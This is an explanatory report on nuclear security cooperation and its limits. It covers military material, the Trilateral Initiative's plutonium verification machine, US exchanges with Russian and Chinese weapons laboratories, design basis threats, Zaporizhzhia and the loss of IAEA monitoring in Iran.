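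In Pakistan, militants have repeatedly attacked military bases thought to be connected with nuclear weapons. In 2012, eight militants wearing Pakistani uniforms and carrying rocket-propelled grenades attacked the Minhas air base. According to IISS, the attackers in these incidents never reached the interior of the bases, and nuclear weapons seem to have been incidental to their motives. American diplomats worried more about employees. In a 2010 cable quoted by The Intercept, the US ambassador in Islamabad wrote that the main concern was that someone working in a government facility "could gradually smuggle enough material out to eventually make a weapon".

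Most of the documented lapses are American or British because those governments and their newspapers publish more about them, so this record is a poor basis for ranking countries. Laura Holgate, who worked on the summits at the White House, writes in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) that stealing a finished weapon would be "extremely difficult". The case for including military material is strongest for naval fuel, bulk metal and oxide, which insiders can take in small amounts.

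### Why governments resisted

Governments most often object on grounds of secrecy, and the objection has some force. A country's plutonium stock limits how many warheads it can build, and details of where and how it stores those warheads would help an enemy planning a first strike as much as they would help a thief. This matters most to countries that have small arsenals and rely on hiding them for deterrence.

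NTI replies that much military material is not in a sensitive form or place, and that Americans and Russians had worked at each other's military sites for years without exposing secrets. This argument is convincing for bulk stocks, but less so for warheads or for governments that have never disclosed the size of their stocks.

A second objection is about sovereignty. Some governments resist outside reviews even of civilian sites because they consider security the state's business alone. IAEA General Conference resolutions state that responsibility for nuclear security within a state "rests entirely with that State". Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who ran the organisation controlling Pakistan's military nuclear programme, suggested that outsiders should take its "solemn word". IISS answers that breaches come to light every year despite such assurances. And if a theft led to a bomb, the victims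 might well live in another country.

The IAEA is the obvious candidate to do the checking, but officials from several countries told IISS researchers that it must remain a technical body dealing with civilian material. Its statute forbids it to further "any military purpose", though IISS reasonably argues that preventing theft does not further one. The agency has also handled weapons material before, when it accounted for what was left of South Africa's dismantled programme.

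The political worry is harder to dismiss. In 2015 Switzerland, which also commissioned the IISS study, proposed adding a paragraph calling for progress on disarmament to the IAEA's annual nuclear security resolution. The paragraph was included after a heated debate. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and Britain, regarded linking disarmament to nuclear security as inappropriate.

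Many countries without nuclear weapons think the link between nuclear security and disarmament is essential. Sixteen of them, including Brazil, Egypt, Indonesia and South Africa, asked for "a more encompassing view" of nuclear challenges in the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on In Larger Security*. A government with nuclear weapons can therefore expect that if it agrees to discuss how it guards its warheads, other countries will ask why it still has them.

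### Ways around the exclusion

IISS thought that amending the physical protection convention again to cover military material was "highly unrealistic for the foreseeable future". Its proposals, like NTI's, are mostly steps that governments could take voluntarily.

**Civilian standards for military material.** The IAEA's recommendations on physical protection are for civilian material, but governments may also use them for "other purposes", which could include guarding military stocks. At the 2014 summit, 35 countries signed a joint statement promising to meet the intent of these recommendations, host periodic peer reviews and make sure the people in charge of security were competent. The IAEA published the statement as INFCIRC/869 so that any member could join. Jordan joined in 2015, and China and India followed around the time of the last summit.

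That left North Korea, Pakistan and Russia as the only nuclear-armed states that had not joined the statement. The statement does not mention military material, and IISS suggested that governments apply it to all the material they hold. But the signatories generally understood it to cover only civilian material. By 2016 only the United States and Britain had told other governments that their military sites met the IAEA's recommendations.

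In an ordinary IAEA peer review, foreign experts visit a country's nuclear sites. For military material, reviewers could instead read the country's regulations or compare how countries vet their staff. NTI also proposed a "trusted agent", a respected expert from the host country or one of its allies, who would inspect the site and vouch for it. But the agent would probably be bound by the host's secrecy laws, so a sceptical rival would have little reason to believe the verdict.

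So far, exchanges on the physical security of nuclear weapons have worked mainly between allies. American, British and French experts met in 2014, and the Americans and British met again in August 2016. Russia took part in similar exchanges with the United States and Britain from 2008 until 2013, when worsening relations ended them.

**Voluntary reporting.** IISS found a precedent in nuclear safety. A 1986 convention obliges governments to notify others of certain nuclear accidents, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states offered to report accidents outside its civilian scope as well. IISS proposed that they do the same for security, either in their reports under resolution 1540 or when parties to the physical protection convention tell each other about their laws. The comparison is imperfect because governments lost little by offering to report serious accidents, which fallout crossing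 borders would reveal anyway, whereas other countries cannot detect a security failure such as a broken alarm.

Reporting is the least demanding measure for governments, but it has not spread. IPFM's *Fissile material stocks* still has official data on weapon material only for the United States and Britain, and uses non-governmental estimates for the rest. China has not declared even its civilian plutonium since its report for 2016. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) says in its 2026 yearbook that nuclear-armed states are generally becoming less open about their arsenals. New START, the last treaty under which the United States and Russia declared their deployed strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

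## Rivals that did cooperate on weapons material

In the 1990s, Russia and China both let American weapons scientists into their weapons institutes, though they later told the summits little or nothing about how they guard their military stocks. The work with Russia lasted more than twenty years, and the exchange with China ended in 1999. Russia, the United States and the IAEA also designed a machine to check weapons plutonium without revealing secrets. No nuclear security treaty required any of this, so each government could choose which sites to open and could stop at any time.

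### Help for Russian weapons sites

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, Russia's nuclear weapons complex ran short of money and struggled to pay its scientists, many of whom left for other jobs or switched to civilian projects. The US government responded with the Nunn–Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, which helped Russia and several other former Soviet states keep their weapons, materials, facilities and experts secure. The two senators it was named after later worked on NTI's study group.

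Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, first visited Russia's two main weapons institutes in 1992. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that Los Alamos and the two other American weapons laboratories, Livermore and Sandia, then started a "lab-to-lab" programme with those institutes. The security part of this work is called material protection, control and accounting. Protection means barriers, alarms and guards, control means limiting who can handle the material, and accounting means measuring it and keeping records so that any loss is noticed. All three were inadequate when the thieves, one of whom used a back door, stole navy fuel in 1993.

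The Americans gained access to secret sites by starting with scientific research. Hecker considers it "always the best place to start" because it builds trust, and he found that joint work on basic physics could open the way to more sensitive subjects. It also helped that the requests came from scientists. In both Russia and China, Hecker found that scientists could arrange scientific work directly with each other, while official business had to go through governments. The Russians had carried out 715 nuclear tests and the Americans 1,054, so the two sides dealt with each other as peers.

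The Stanley Center's *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation* describes more than two decades of joint work to establish modern security and accounting systems. It credits the improvement in Russia to both cooperation and the country's own efforts, whose effects are hard to separate. From 2008 to 2013, Britain also held exchanges with Russia on protecting nuclear weapons.

Most of the joint work in Russia stopped at the end of 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea. The Ukraine crisis affected every part of the relationship, according to *Dialogue on Nuclear Nonproliferation under Trump Administration* (2025), a study by the PIR Center, a Russian research institute. It cites former State Department official Robert Einhorn, who noted that Russia had also broken off nonproliferation discussions.

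American officials defended the military exclusion in 2008 by saying that they wanted "complete flexibility", and the programme in Russia gave both governments that flexibility. Because Russia had not committed to continuing the following year, it could accept help at sites that no treaty could have opened. It was also free to stop once relations collapsed. The equipment stayed in place, but the Americans could no longer see how well the Russians maintained it.

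### Checking plutonium without seeing it

The Trilateral Initiative was meant to address a different risk, that a government might take back plutonium it had promised to remove from its weapons programme. Russia proposed it, according to Mayhew's *Verification Is Possible* (2021). The American and Russian energy ministers announced it with the head of the IAEA on 17 September 1996, and that November the three parties toured American plutonium sites, according to a paper in the library of the professional society INMM. Each government would decide how much excess material to submit but could not withdraw it afterwards, and IAEA inspectors would monitor it indefinitely.

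This was closer to safeguards than to nuclear security, because the suspect was the state that owned the material. But the planned stores would have had monitoring systems to confirm the identity and location of every item at all times, and these would have exposed theft as well as cheating by the government.

Much of the plutonium was still in weapon parts, whose mass, shape and exact composition were secret. The two governments could have converted it into ordinary metal or oxide first, but Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the Initiative, warned in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) that this could take decades. Normal inspections were also impossible, because inspectors take samples and measure every nuclear property as precisely as they can. Letting them do so would have broken American and Russian law, as well as Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids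 the nuclear-weapon states to help other countries make weapons.

Experts from the three parties went through every measurement method the IAEA used and concluded that all of them could reveal secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. So they decided to keep the data inside a machine and let the inspectors see only the answers to three questions:

1. Does the container hold plutonium?
2. Is the plutonium weapons-grade, meaning at least 93% plutonium-239?
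3. Does its mass exceed a threshold set for that facility?

For the first two questions, the machine measured gamma rays. Each plutonium isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a good enough detector can tell which isotopes are present and in what proportions. For the mass, the machine counted neutrons. Plutonium-240 nuclei sometimes split spontaneously and release several neutrons at once, and the number of these bursts shows how much plutonium-240 there is. Combining that amount with the isotope proportions gives the total mass of plutonium. For example, if the neutrons indicated 0.2 kg of plutonium-240 and the gamma rays showed that this isotope made up 5% of the plutonium, the container would hold 4 kg of plutonium.

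Inspectors would see none of these numbers. The machine compared each result with an unclassified reference value and showed a green light for yes or a red one for no. With a 2 kg threshold, for example, they would learn from a green light only that the container held more than 2 kg. A shielded enclosure kept signals from leaking out and outsiders from interfering with the electronics, and a security circuit shut the system down if anyone opened it. Engineers call this arrangement an information barrier.

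The inspectors also needed some assurance that the green light was not wired to stay on, so the plan included reference samples of plutonium, some that should pass each test and some that should fail. After a container passed, inspectors would seal it and monitor it until it reached a conversion plant. Shea explained at a seminar that they would test it again there before it entered a closed process that turned its contents into an unclassified form, and then check what came out. The seminar is described in *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP).

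The method could show that a box held weapons-grade plutonium but not that the plutonium had come from a warhead. Shea listed confirming its origin as a possible later step, outside the Initiative's scope. The experts also worked out the method only for plutonium, while most of the world's military material is HEU.

Rivals built this system together. Fifteen scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore, two Russian institutes and the IAEA wrote a technical paper on it, *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001). By then the governments had also chosen sites, including a new storage building at Mayak in Russia. IAEA officials held four rounds of talks about the checks there, and their talks with the Americans about a store at the Savannah River site in South Carolina were well advanced.

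### Why nobody used it

In September 2002 the American and Russian governments declared that the Initiative had completed its task. They promised further talks in the same three-way format "without delay", but never held any. Shea says elections had brought in new leaders in both countries, who decided to "call it a success, and walk away". This is an insider's complaint, but Mayhew agrees that the Initiative mainly lacked political will.

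The hardest remaining technical problem, which Shea called the IAEA's "most challenging" task, was getting all three parties to trust the same machine. The host country feared that the machine might hide a spying device, while the IAEA feared that the host had rigged it. If the IAEA supplied the equipment, American or Russian security officials would test it by undisclosed methods, and they might reject it without explanation or even keep it. If the host supplied it, the reference samples would give only limited assurance, since a rigged machine could measure the samples correctly and still show green for a fake. The parties agreed to design, build and test the equipment jointly, but the Initiative ended before they had settled how.

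They also disagreed about when inspections could end. Everyone accepted that the IAEA could stop inspecting material once it was "practically irrecoverable", but they argued at length over that phrase. No one had decided who would pay, either. One unofficial estimate put the cost of inspections at $10 million a year, which was small compared with the $6.6 billion the United States then expected to spend disposing of 34 tonnes of surplus plutonium. Russia expected to spend about $2 billion on the same amount.

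Mayhew thinks more time would probably have settled all of these disputes, and later work on the machine supports him on the engineering. American and Russian scientists continued without the IAEA, and by 2010 they had demonstrated a prototype to the satisfaction of Russian security officials. But the IAEA never authenticated it. Rockwood and Shea (2015), in *IAEA Verification of Fissile Material in Support of Nuclear Disarmament*, describe the scheme as ready for any nuclear-armed state to finish and use, but finishing it would mean solving authentication, which was the hardest problem from the start.

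The lawyers made similar progress. Under their existing agreements with the IAEA, the two governments could withdraw material from inspection whenever they liked, so the parties drafted a new model agreement, which had reached its ninth version by late 2001. They expected it to cover most of the 68 tonnes of plutonium that the two governments had agreed to dispose of. If they had signed it, the plutonium would have stayed under inspection even after Russia abandoned the disposal agreement in 2025.

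Other governments have taken up parts of the idea. In 2019 and 2022, France and Germany led exercises in which inspectors practiced checking that nobody diverted material while a warhead was dismantled out of their sight, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project.

The Initiative weakens the argument that military material must be excluded to protect secrets. American and Russian weapons scientists concluded that outsiders could check stored plutonium without learning secrets, but they could not give new presidents a reason to pursue the checks.

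### Los Alamos and the Chinese weapons laboratories

American and Chinese weapons scientists made contact before their governments had planned it. Their go-between was Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, who had befriended a Los Alamos scientist when both worked in Copenhagen in the 1960s. Yang had close ties to China's weapons programme, which were not widely known even in China. He visited Los Alamos with a Chinese delegation in 1978, and in 1982 he arranged for Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, to visit the Lop Nur nuclear test site, where no Westerner had been before. Agnew went as a private citizen, was shown the tunnels and brought back rock samples that Los Alamos wanted for its seismic studies of Chinese tests.

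Both sides were plainly collecting intelligence. In 1990, a five-person Los Alamos team toured Lop Nur and other Chinese weapons sites. Three of its members worked on foreign intelligence analysis. The Chinese knew that only the other two were full-fledged weapons scientists, but let the whole team in. When Chinese weapons officials asked to see the Nevada test site in return in 1994, the US Energy Department refused.

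Hecker had seen the state of security in the Russian nuclear complex and wanted to know whether China's was similar. On his first trip to China, in March 1994, he visited the China Institute of Atomic Energy near Beijing, a civilian institute that had once worked on weapons, and found its safety and security practices "lax or non-existent". That October he led a team to Mianyang in Sichuan, the main site of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. That week the academy tested a nuclear device at Lop Nur without telling its guests.

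In a white paper for the Energy Department, Los Alamos had already argued that the United States would benefit if China's weapons were safer. Its scientists had concluded that Chinese warheads relied on careful handling instead of safe design. The designs apparently did not rule out a significant nuclear yield if a warhead's conventional explosives accidentally detonated at one point. They also seemed to lack the less sensitive explosives that make such accidents unlikely.

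The State Department approved a programme in July 1994 but limited it to nonproliferation and safeguards. Officials from six agencies oversaw it, and most of them worried about Chinese spying and China's links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. The Energy Department brought in its other laboratories, and China brought in its civilian ones. Hecker complains that Los Alamos lost its close ties with the Chinese weapons scientists, the people it most needed to reach, because of this bureaucracy.

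The two sides held five major workshops in the first two years. In June 1998 they spent a week at the China Institute of Atomic Energy showing Chinese officials how locks, sensors and accounting could work as one system. China's weapons academy took part in these demonstrations alongside the civilian institute. Hecker hoped that success on these less sensitive subjects would eventually lead to talks on warhead safety.

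### The Cox Report

The exchange ended because of a congressional investigation. In 1998 the US House of Representatives set up a select committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether two American companies had passed missile technology to China while using Chinese rockets to launch satellites. In October the committee widened its inquiry to include spying on the weapons laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, a warhead used on American submarine missiles.

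The Cox Report, classified when it was finished in January 1999, concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. In March the *New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors never charged him with spying, but they had him held in solitary confinement for copying restricted files to an unsecured computer, until he pleaded guilty to one count and the judge released him with an apology. Hecker calls Lee's security violations "egregious" but says that nobody has ever proved the allegations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

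In April 1999 a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reported to the director of central intelligence that China had also obtained classified American warhead information by spying. The panel said this had probably sped up China's work on future weapons, and thought it more likely that China had used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also urged the government to assess how contacts between the laboratories benefited safety and nonproliferation before ending those contacts.

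The joint programme is an unlikely source of the W88 leak, because the informant came forward in 1995, before the first workshop in 1996 and the first joint projects in 1997. Earlier visits are harder to rule out, since Chinese scientists had been coming to Los Alamos from the 1970s. Hecker ran the laboratory for much of that time, so he has an obvious interest in the question.

The Chinese government cut off all contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years. When Hecker tried to restart the exchange in 2004, Hu Side, the retired head of the Chinese weapons academy, was in favour. But General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of China's nuclear weapons work, insisted on a letter from a senior American official saying that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear weapons agency, got the Bush administration to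 accept "legal" but not "mutually beneficial". Hu explained that the report had humiliated Chinese weapons scientists, because even their families believed they owed their success to theft. Barack Obama said in 2008 that he supported resuming the exchanges, but his administration did not write the letter either.

Work with Chinese civilian bodies survived and in some ways flourished. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the Americans helped improve protection at eleven facilities that held radioactive sources. In 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing. Hecker gives inconsistent accounts of how much this cooperation helped military sites. He says in one place that nobody on the American side is sure how much the weapons complex adopted, and in another that cooperation "greatly enhanced" security at all Chinese nuclear sites. The first statement fits better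 with his complaint that the Cox Report had cut off his direct contact.

Hecker's account also contains the critics' best argument against the programme. He believes China's weapons scientists wanted to learn how American laboratories worked more than they wanted particular secrets, and they later rebuilt their academy along similar lines. Hu told him in 2004 that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting and accounting for nuclear material. The rest were much more interested in the basic science behind maintaining warheads without testing them. To get Chinese plutonium better guarded, the Americans would therefore have had to offer something useful to Chinese weapons designers. Hecker thinks the exchange was worthwhile. Chinese weapons institutes have also cooperated with Russian ones since the early 1990s, mainly on science relevant to weapons rather than on security,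 and a Chinese letter shows that they were still doing so in 2020.

Official American contact with China on nuclear security has since stalled too, according to NTI (2026). In July 2026 NTI and two Chinese organisations held unofficial expert talks at the training centre, one of several such meetings since 2018.

### When rivals share safety technology

While Agnew was at Lop Nur in 1982, his hosts asked for help with permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent a thief or rogue officer from detonating a warhead without the right code. Agnew took the request to Washington. By his account, Energy Department officials refused because they thought the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade such help, a decision he considered very short-sighted.

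The legal argument looks weak. Article I forbids helping "any non-nuclear-weapon State" to make weapons, but China tested its first bomb in 1964, and the treaty counts any country that had tested one before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state. The article also forbids giving anyone weapons or control of them, but supplying a lock for a weapon China had already built would do neither. Officials may have had better reasons, such as protecting the design of American locks, but Agnew does not mention any.

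In a 2024 study, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined when states share nuclear safety and security technology with their rivals. His cases, which include both successes and failures, come from American cooperation with the Soviet Union, then Russia, and with China. According to the summary in Hatz (2025), *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Ding's answer is that sharing depends on how complex the technology is and how much the two sides trust each other. Complex technology is hard to pass on in a document, so engineers from both countries have to work together. Because this risks exposing each side's sensitive information, it requires a high degree of trust.

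The explanation fits the contrast between accounting systems and warhead locks. American scientists could demonstrate detectors and inventory software in Beijing in 1998 without discussing how anyone's bombs worked. A permissive action link has to sit deep enough inside a warhead that a thief cannot bypass it, so an engineer who helped to fit one would learn a good deal about the warhead. The Trilateral Initiative suggests an addition to the theory, since its information barrier was meant to make complex cooperation possible with less trust. The barrier only partly worked, because the two governments and the IAEA still had to trust the machine.

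Trust is harder to use as an explanation, because it may be as much a result of cooperation as a cause. Hecker and his colleagues started with joint physics because they expected it to create trust. It also matters whose trust is meant. In 2004 the weapons scientists on both sides wanted to resume, but a dispute between their governments over two words in a letter stopped them. The technology that Russia accepted in 2004 was no more complex in 2014, when the work there mostly stopped.

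There are few such cases, and in those Ding studies, the United States has the technology to share. They are better evidence of when Americans were willing to help a rival than of what the rival does when refused. By 1994, Los Alamos suspected that Russia had helped China with its nuclear weapon locks. If so, the American refusal delayed the locks by about twelve years at most. Ding applies his findings to proposals for similar locks on AI models, where the owner of the better lock would also have to choose whether to share it with a rival.

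## When the adversary is a state: operators' duties, Zaporizhzhia and Iran

The treaties leave each government to decide how strong a nuclear plant's defences must be. Governments usually do this by writing a design basis threat, a description of the attackers that a nuclear operator must defend against. The government is responsible for anyone stronger, including other countries' armed forces. Two wars have tested this division of responsibility, at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia power station and at Iran's enrichment plants.

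### How a government writes a design basis threat

The IAEA's non-binding 2021 guide, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, sets out the usual method for assessing threats. Intelligence agencies, police, the armed forces and the nuclear regulator first pool what they know about possible attackers. They then discard reports that are not credible and describe the remaining groups by features such as numbers, weapons, technical skill, money, willingness to die and access to insiders. Governments normally keep the result secret.

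One authority, often the regulator, then turns this assessment into a design basis threat in five tasks:

1. **Screening.** It drops groups that lack the ability or the motive to cause serious harm. It must not drop a group just because the plant's existing fences would stop it, since the operator might then remove the fences as unnecessary.
2. **Grouping.** It combines similar attackers into types. Each type should be one that could really exist, so officials should not simply add up the worst features of every group.
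3. **Adjusting for policy.** Doubts about the intelligence are a reason to assume stronger attackers, and the cost of protection is a reason to assume weaker ones.
4. **Tailoring.** It allows for the location and design of each site.
5. **Finalising.** It consults other agencies and the companies affected, then settles the text.

The operator works out how such attackers might strike, designs defences to stop them and, where the law requires it, submits a security plan for the regulator's approval.

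The government also has to set a level of attacker capability above which it takes over primary responsibility, because a company's guards may not be able to cope. The operator may still help to resist a stronger attack or limit the damage, and the government is supposed to plan for that help.

The guide's examples of adversaries are terrorists, other criminals and extremists. It does not mention governments, but it draws its dividing line by what attackers can do, not by who sent them. A government could therefore require a plant to stop a small team of foreign agents, and the plant would need many of the same defences against terrorists anyway. The method's weak point is its third task, which lets officials leave out attackers they believe to be real because stopping them would cost too much.

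### The enemy-of-the-state rule

The United States has a separate rule that does depend on who the attacker is. It arose from a dispute over a Florida power company's 1966 application to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, asked to intervene in the licensing hearing because he feared that Cuba might bomb the plant. He argued that the relevant risk was an attack at any time between 1970 and 2011, when the company expected to run the reactors.

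The hearing board asked the Atomic Energy Commission whether it should consider enemy attack. The commission, which had approved a draft rule on the subject a few days earlier, told the board not to consider it. It adopted the final rule in September 1967. The current text is in *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the regulation of civilian reactors. An applicant for a reactor licence does not have to provide "design features or other measures for the specific purpose of protection" against attacks or sabotage by an enemy of the United States, whether "a foreign government or other person". The NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts* repeats the exclusion for newer kinds of licence and for standard reactor designs.

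Siegel, representing himself, challenged both the licence and the rule in a federal appeals court. The D.C. Circuit's *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968) records the commission's three reasons for the rule. First, a private company cannot predict what an enemy will use or design a plant to withstand it. Second, defending the country is traditionally the job of the armed forces, and the whole nation shares the risk. Third, much of the relevant information is secret, and public hearings are a bad place to discuss the rest.

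The case depended on the meaning of the licensing standard in the Atomic Energy Act, under which a reactor must not harm "the common defense and security". Siegel thought this covered enemy attack. The court decided that Congress had meant things like keeping nuclear material available to the military and out of disloyal hands. Applicants had to show that a plant was secure against their "own treachery, negligence, or incapacity", but not that it could survive whatever a foreign enemy might possess in 1984. The court understood the commission to have decided that such a requirement would stifle the civilian use of nuclear energy in the United States, a decision Congress had given it the power to make.

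The commission was probably right about that, since no company could afford to build a reactor that would survive a modern air force. But the court ruled only on the company's duties, and did not require anyone to show that the armed forces had a plan to defend Turkey Point.

The rule is also narrower than the state-adversary exclusion in the treaties, because it applies to attacks and sabotage and its text does not mention theft. This matters little at an ordinary power reactor, where the spent fuel is too heavy and radioactive to attract thieves, but the few American fuel plants that hold large amounts of weapons-usable material must be able to stop thieves whoever sent them.

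### What American guards must be able to stop

The NRC wrote its first design basis threat in the late 1970s. It ordered a stronger one in 2003, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and rewrote the regulation in 2007 after Congress gave it twelve factors to consider. Power reactors must defend against sabotage. Fuel plants with large amounts of highly enriched uranium or plutonium must also defend against theft.

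The public part of the 2007 rule describes well-informed attackers who are willing to kill or be killed. They may have inside help, split into several groups, come from several directions and use a vehicle bomb on land or water. The number of attackers and their weapons are classified. The NRC (2007) explained that the rule covered the largest force against which private guards "can reasonably be expected to defend". Those guards can generally carry only weapons that civilians may own.

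Commenters on the draft asked how this related to the rule about enemies of the United States, and whether a group like al-Qaeda counted as an enemy. The commission did not answer the question about al-Qaeda directly. It replied that the design basis threat takes no account of attackers' "identity, sponsorship, or nationality", so an attack can be too strong for the guards without coming from an enemy state. The two tests work together like this:

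| Attacker | What a US reactor operator must do |
|---|---|
| Terrorists within the design basis threat | Stop them |
| Terrorists in a hijacked airliner | Limit the damage; new reactor designs must also withstand a crash |
| Foreign agents no stronger than those terrorists | Nothing aimed specifically at them, though the same defences stand in their way |
| A foreign air force | Nothing specific, though measures against fire and explosion would help |

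Some commenters argued that if private guards could not stop an airliner, the federal government should take over their job. The NRC replied that it had no power to order this, and that a separate federal force inside a plant would confuse the chain of command in an emergency. It relied on the armed forces and aviation authorities to stop aircraft. It also refused to define where the operator's responsibility ended and the government's began, calling a fixed boundary "neither possible nor desirable". It expected everyone to use whatever resources they had.

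The commission's reason was that a fixed boundary might encourage guards to stop fighting once an attack looked too big. But without one, a reactor's neighbours cannot tell whether anyone has prepared for an attack beyond the design basis threat.

Guards do not always succeed even against attackers below that limit. The NRC tests them with mock attacks, and the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014) reports that 11 of the 23 inspections in 2012 found failings, nearly all of them minor. In one exercise the mock attackers disabled or destroyed a complete set of vital equipment. Critics also complained that the design basis threat left out weapons that terrorists commonly use, such as rocket-propelled grenades. In January 2009 a staff proposal to assume stronger attackers failed when the commissioners split two to two.

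American rules may soon become looser. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), proposed in June, would replace many detailed requirements with broader performance goals. The commission estimates that this would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, and says plants would still be protected against credible threats. The Union of Concerned Scientists predicts in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that owners would "dramatically weaken" their defences to save money.

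### Zaporizhzhia

Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, Europe's largest, with six reactors, on 4 March 2022, in the second week of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The fighting set fire to a training building on the site. A plant's guards could not be expected to stop an invading army, so defending the station was the Ukrainian government's job, and its forces lost.

The main danger at Zaporizhzhia was that fighting would cut the power for the cooling pumps or hit a reactor building, either of which could release radioactive material. Theft was a lesser worry, because the station's fuel is not weapons-usable and Russia has far more nuclear material than it needs.

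The seizure also showed that the arrangement assumes the government responsible for a plant controls it. In October 2022 Russia claimed the station as its property and assigned it to a Russian operating company, but almost all other governments still regard it as Ukrainian. Ukraine is therefore legally responsible for security at a plant its officials cannot enter, while Russia, the attacking state, decides who guards it.

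The IAEA has no troops and cannot order a government to leave. Two days before the seizure, its director general, Rafael Grossi, set out seven conditions, or "pillars", for keeping any plant safe and secure during a war:

1. The buildings, fuel ponds and waste stores stay physically intact.
2. All safety and security systems work at all times.
3. Staff can do their jobs and make decisions without undue pressure.
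4. The plant has a secure power supply from outside.
5. Supplies and transport to the site continue.
6. Radiation monitoring and emergency plans work.
7. The plant can communicate reliably with its regulator.

Grossi based these on existing safety and security guidance. The IAEA can apply them without deciding who is in the right, so it can work with both sides. Its governing board, however, voted 26 to 2 to deplore Russia's actions, with Russia and China voting against.

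Agency experts reached the station in September 2022 and have stayed there in rotation since. In May 2023 Grossi asked the UN Security Council to support five further principles for this plant alone, including that nobody should attack the plant, attack from it, or store heavy weapons there. Neither side signed an agreement to follow them.

By late 2026 the plant was still on the front line. On 25 November it lost its only remaining external power line, reportedly because of military activity. It was the 28th time since the invasion that the station had depended on emergency diesel generators, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). The operators turned off the heating on site to save fuel and ran the cooling pumps only some of the time. They had enough diesel for more than ten days. All six reactors were already shut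 down, so the pumps had less heat to remove, but they were still needed.

Grossi responded by trying to arrange a local ceasefire so that engineers could repair the line. It would be the ninth. Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026) reports that he had arranged seven by mid-September. Reuters' *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026) reports that each side routinely accuses the other of endangering the plant. Earlier that month, Grossi had called for an immediate end to attacks on the station's staff, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026).

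The IAEA's presence at Zaporizhzhia has led the Russian and Ukrainian armies to repeatedly stop shooting in a small area so that electricians could work, which no nuclear security treaty provides for. It has also given outsiders a neutral account of the plant's condition, written by people who live there. But the agency has not been able to stop the attacks or get control of the plant returned to Ukraine. Its work there depends on Russia's permission, because Russian soldiers control the site.

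### Iran

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and on 22 June the United States joined in with heavy bombs designed to reach underground halls. The twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants Iran was then operating, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). IAEA inspectors had been visiting those plants under Iran's safeguards agreement.

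The IAEA estimated that when the bombing started, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is weapons-usable. This uranium contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Iran stored it as uranium hexafluoride in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so it could have been moved without heavy equipment.

Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence where all of that uranium is. The Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the agency told its members it had no information on the stockpile and was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities". Arete News' *Iran nuclear dispute returns to Security Council on verification gap* (2026) reports Iran's reply that war had made inspections impossible. By mid-November Iran had not let inspectors back into any of the bombed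 sites.

The agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in twenty years. The formal reason, which predated the war, was that Iran had failed to cooperate with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025, but inspectors have never seen it. In its November report, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*, the agency said it did not know the plant's exact location "or whether it contains nuclear material".

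Governments usually discuss these facts as a safeguards problem, because they fear that Iran will use the uranium for a weapon. But the loss of inspectors also matters for ordinary nuclear security. If a corrupt official or an armed group took a few cylinders, Iran might discover it, but the rest of the world would have no independent way to find out. Outsiders might also be unable to tell a theft from a secret transfer by the Iranian government. Nuclear security cooperation did not cover military attacks by states, yet such attacks removed one of the checks that would help reveal theft by anyone else.

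Supporters of the strikes would answer that an Iranian bomb was the greater danger and that the strikes made one less likely. In their favor, the strikes destroyed most of Iran's known capacity to enrich uranium. But thieves could use the uranium Iran had already enriched, and the bombing made that stock harder to monitor.

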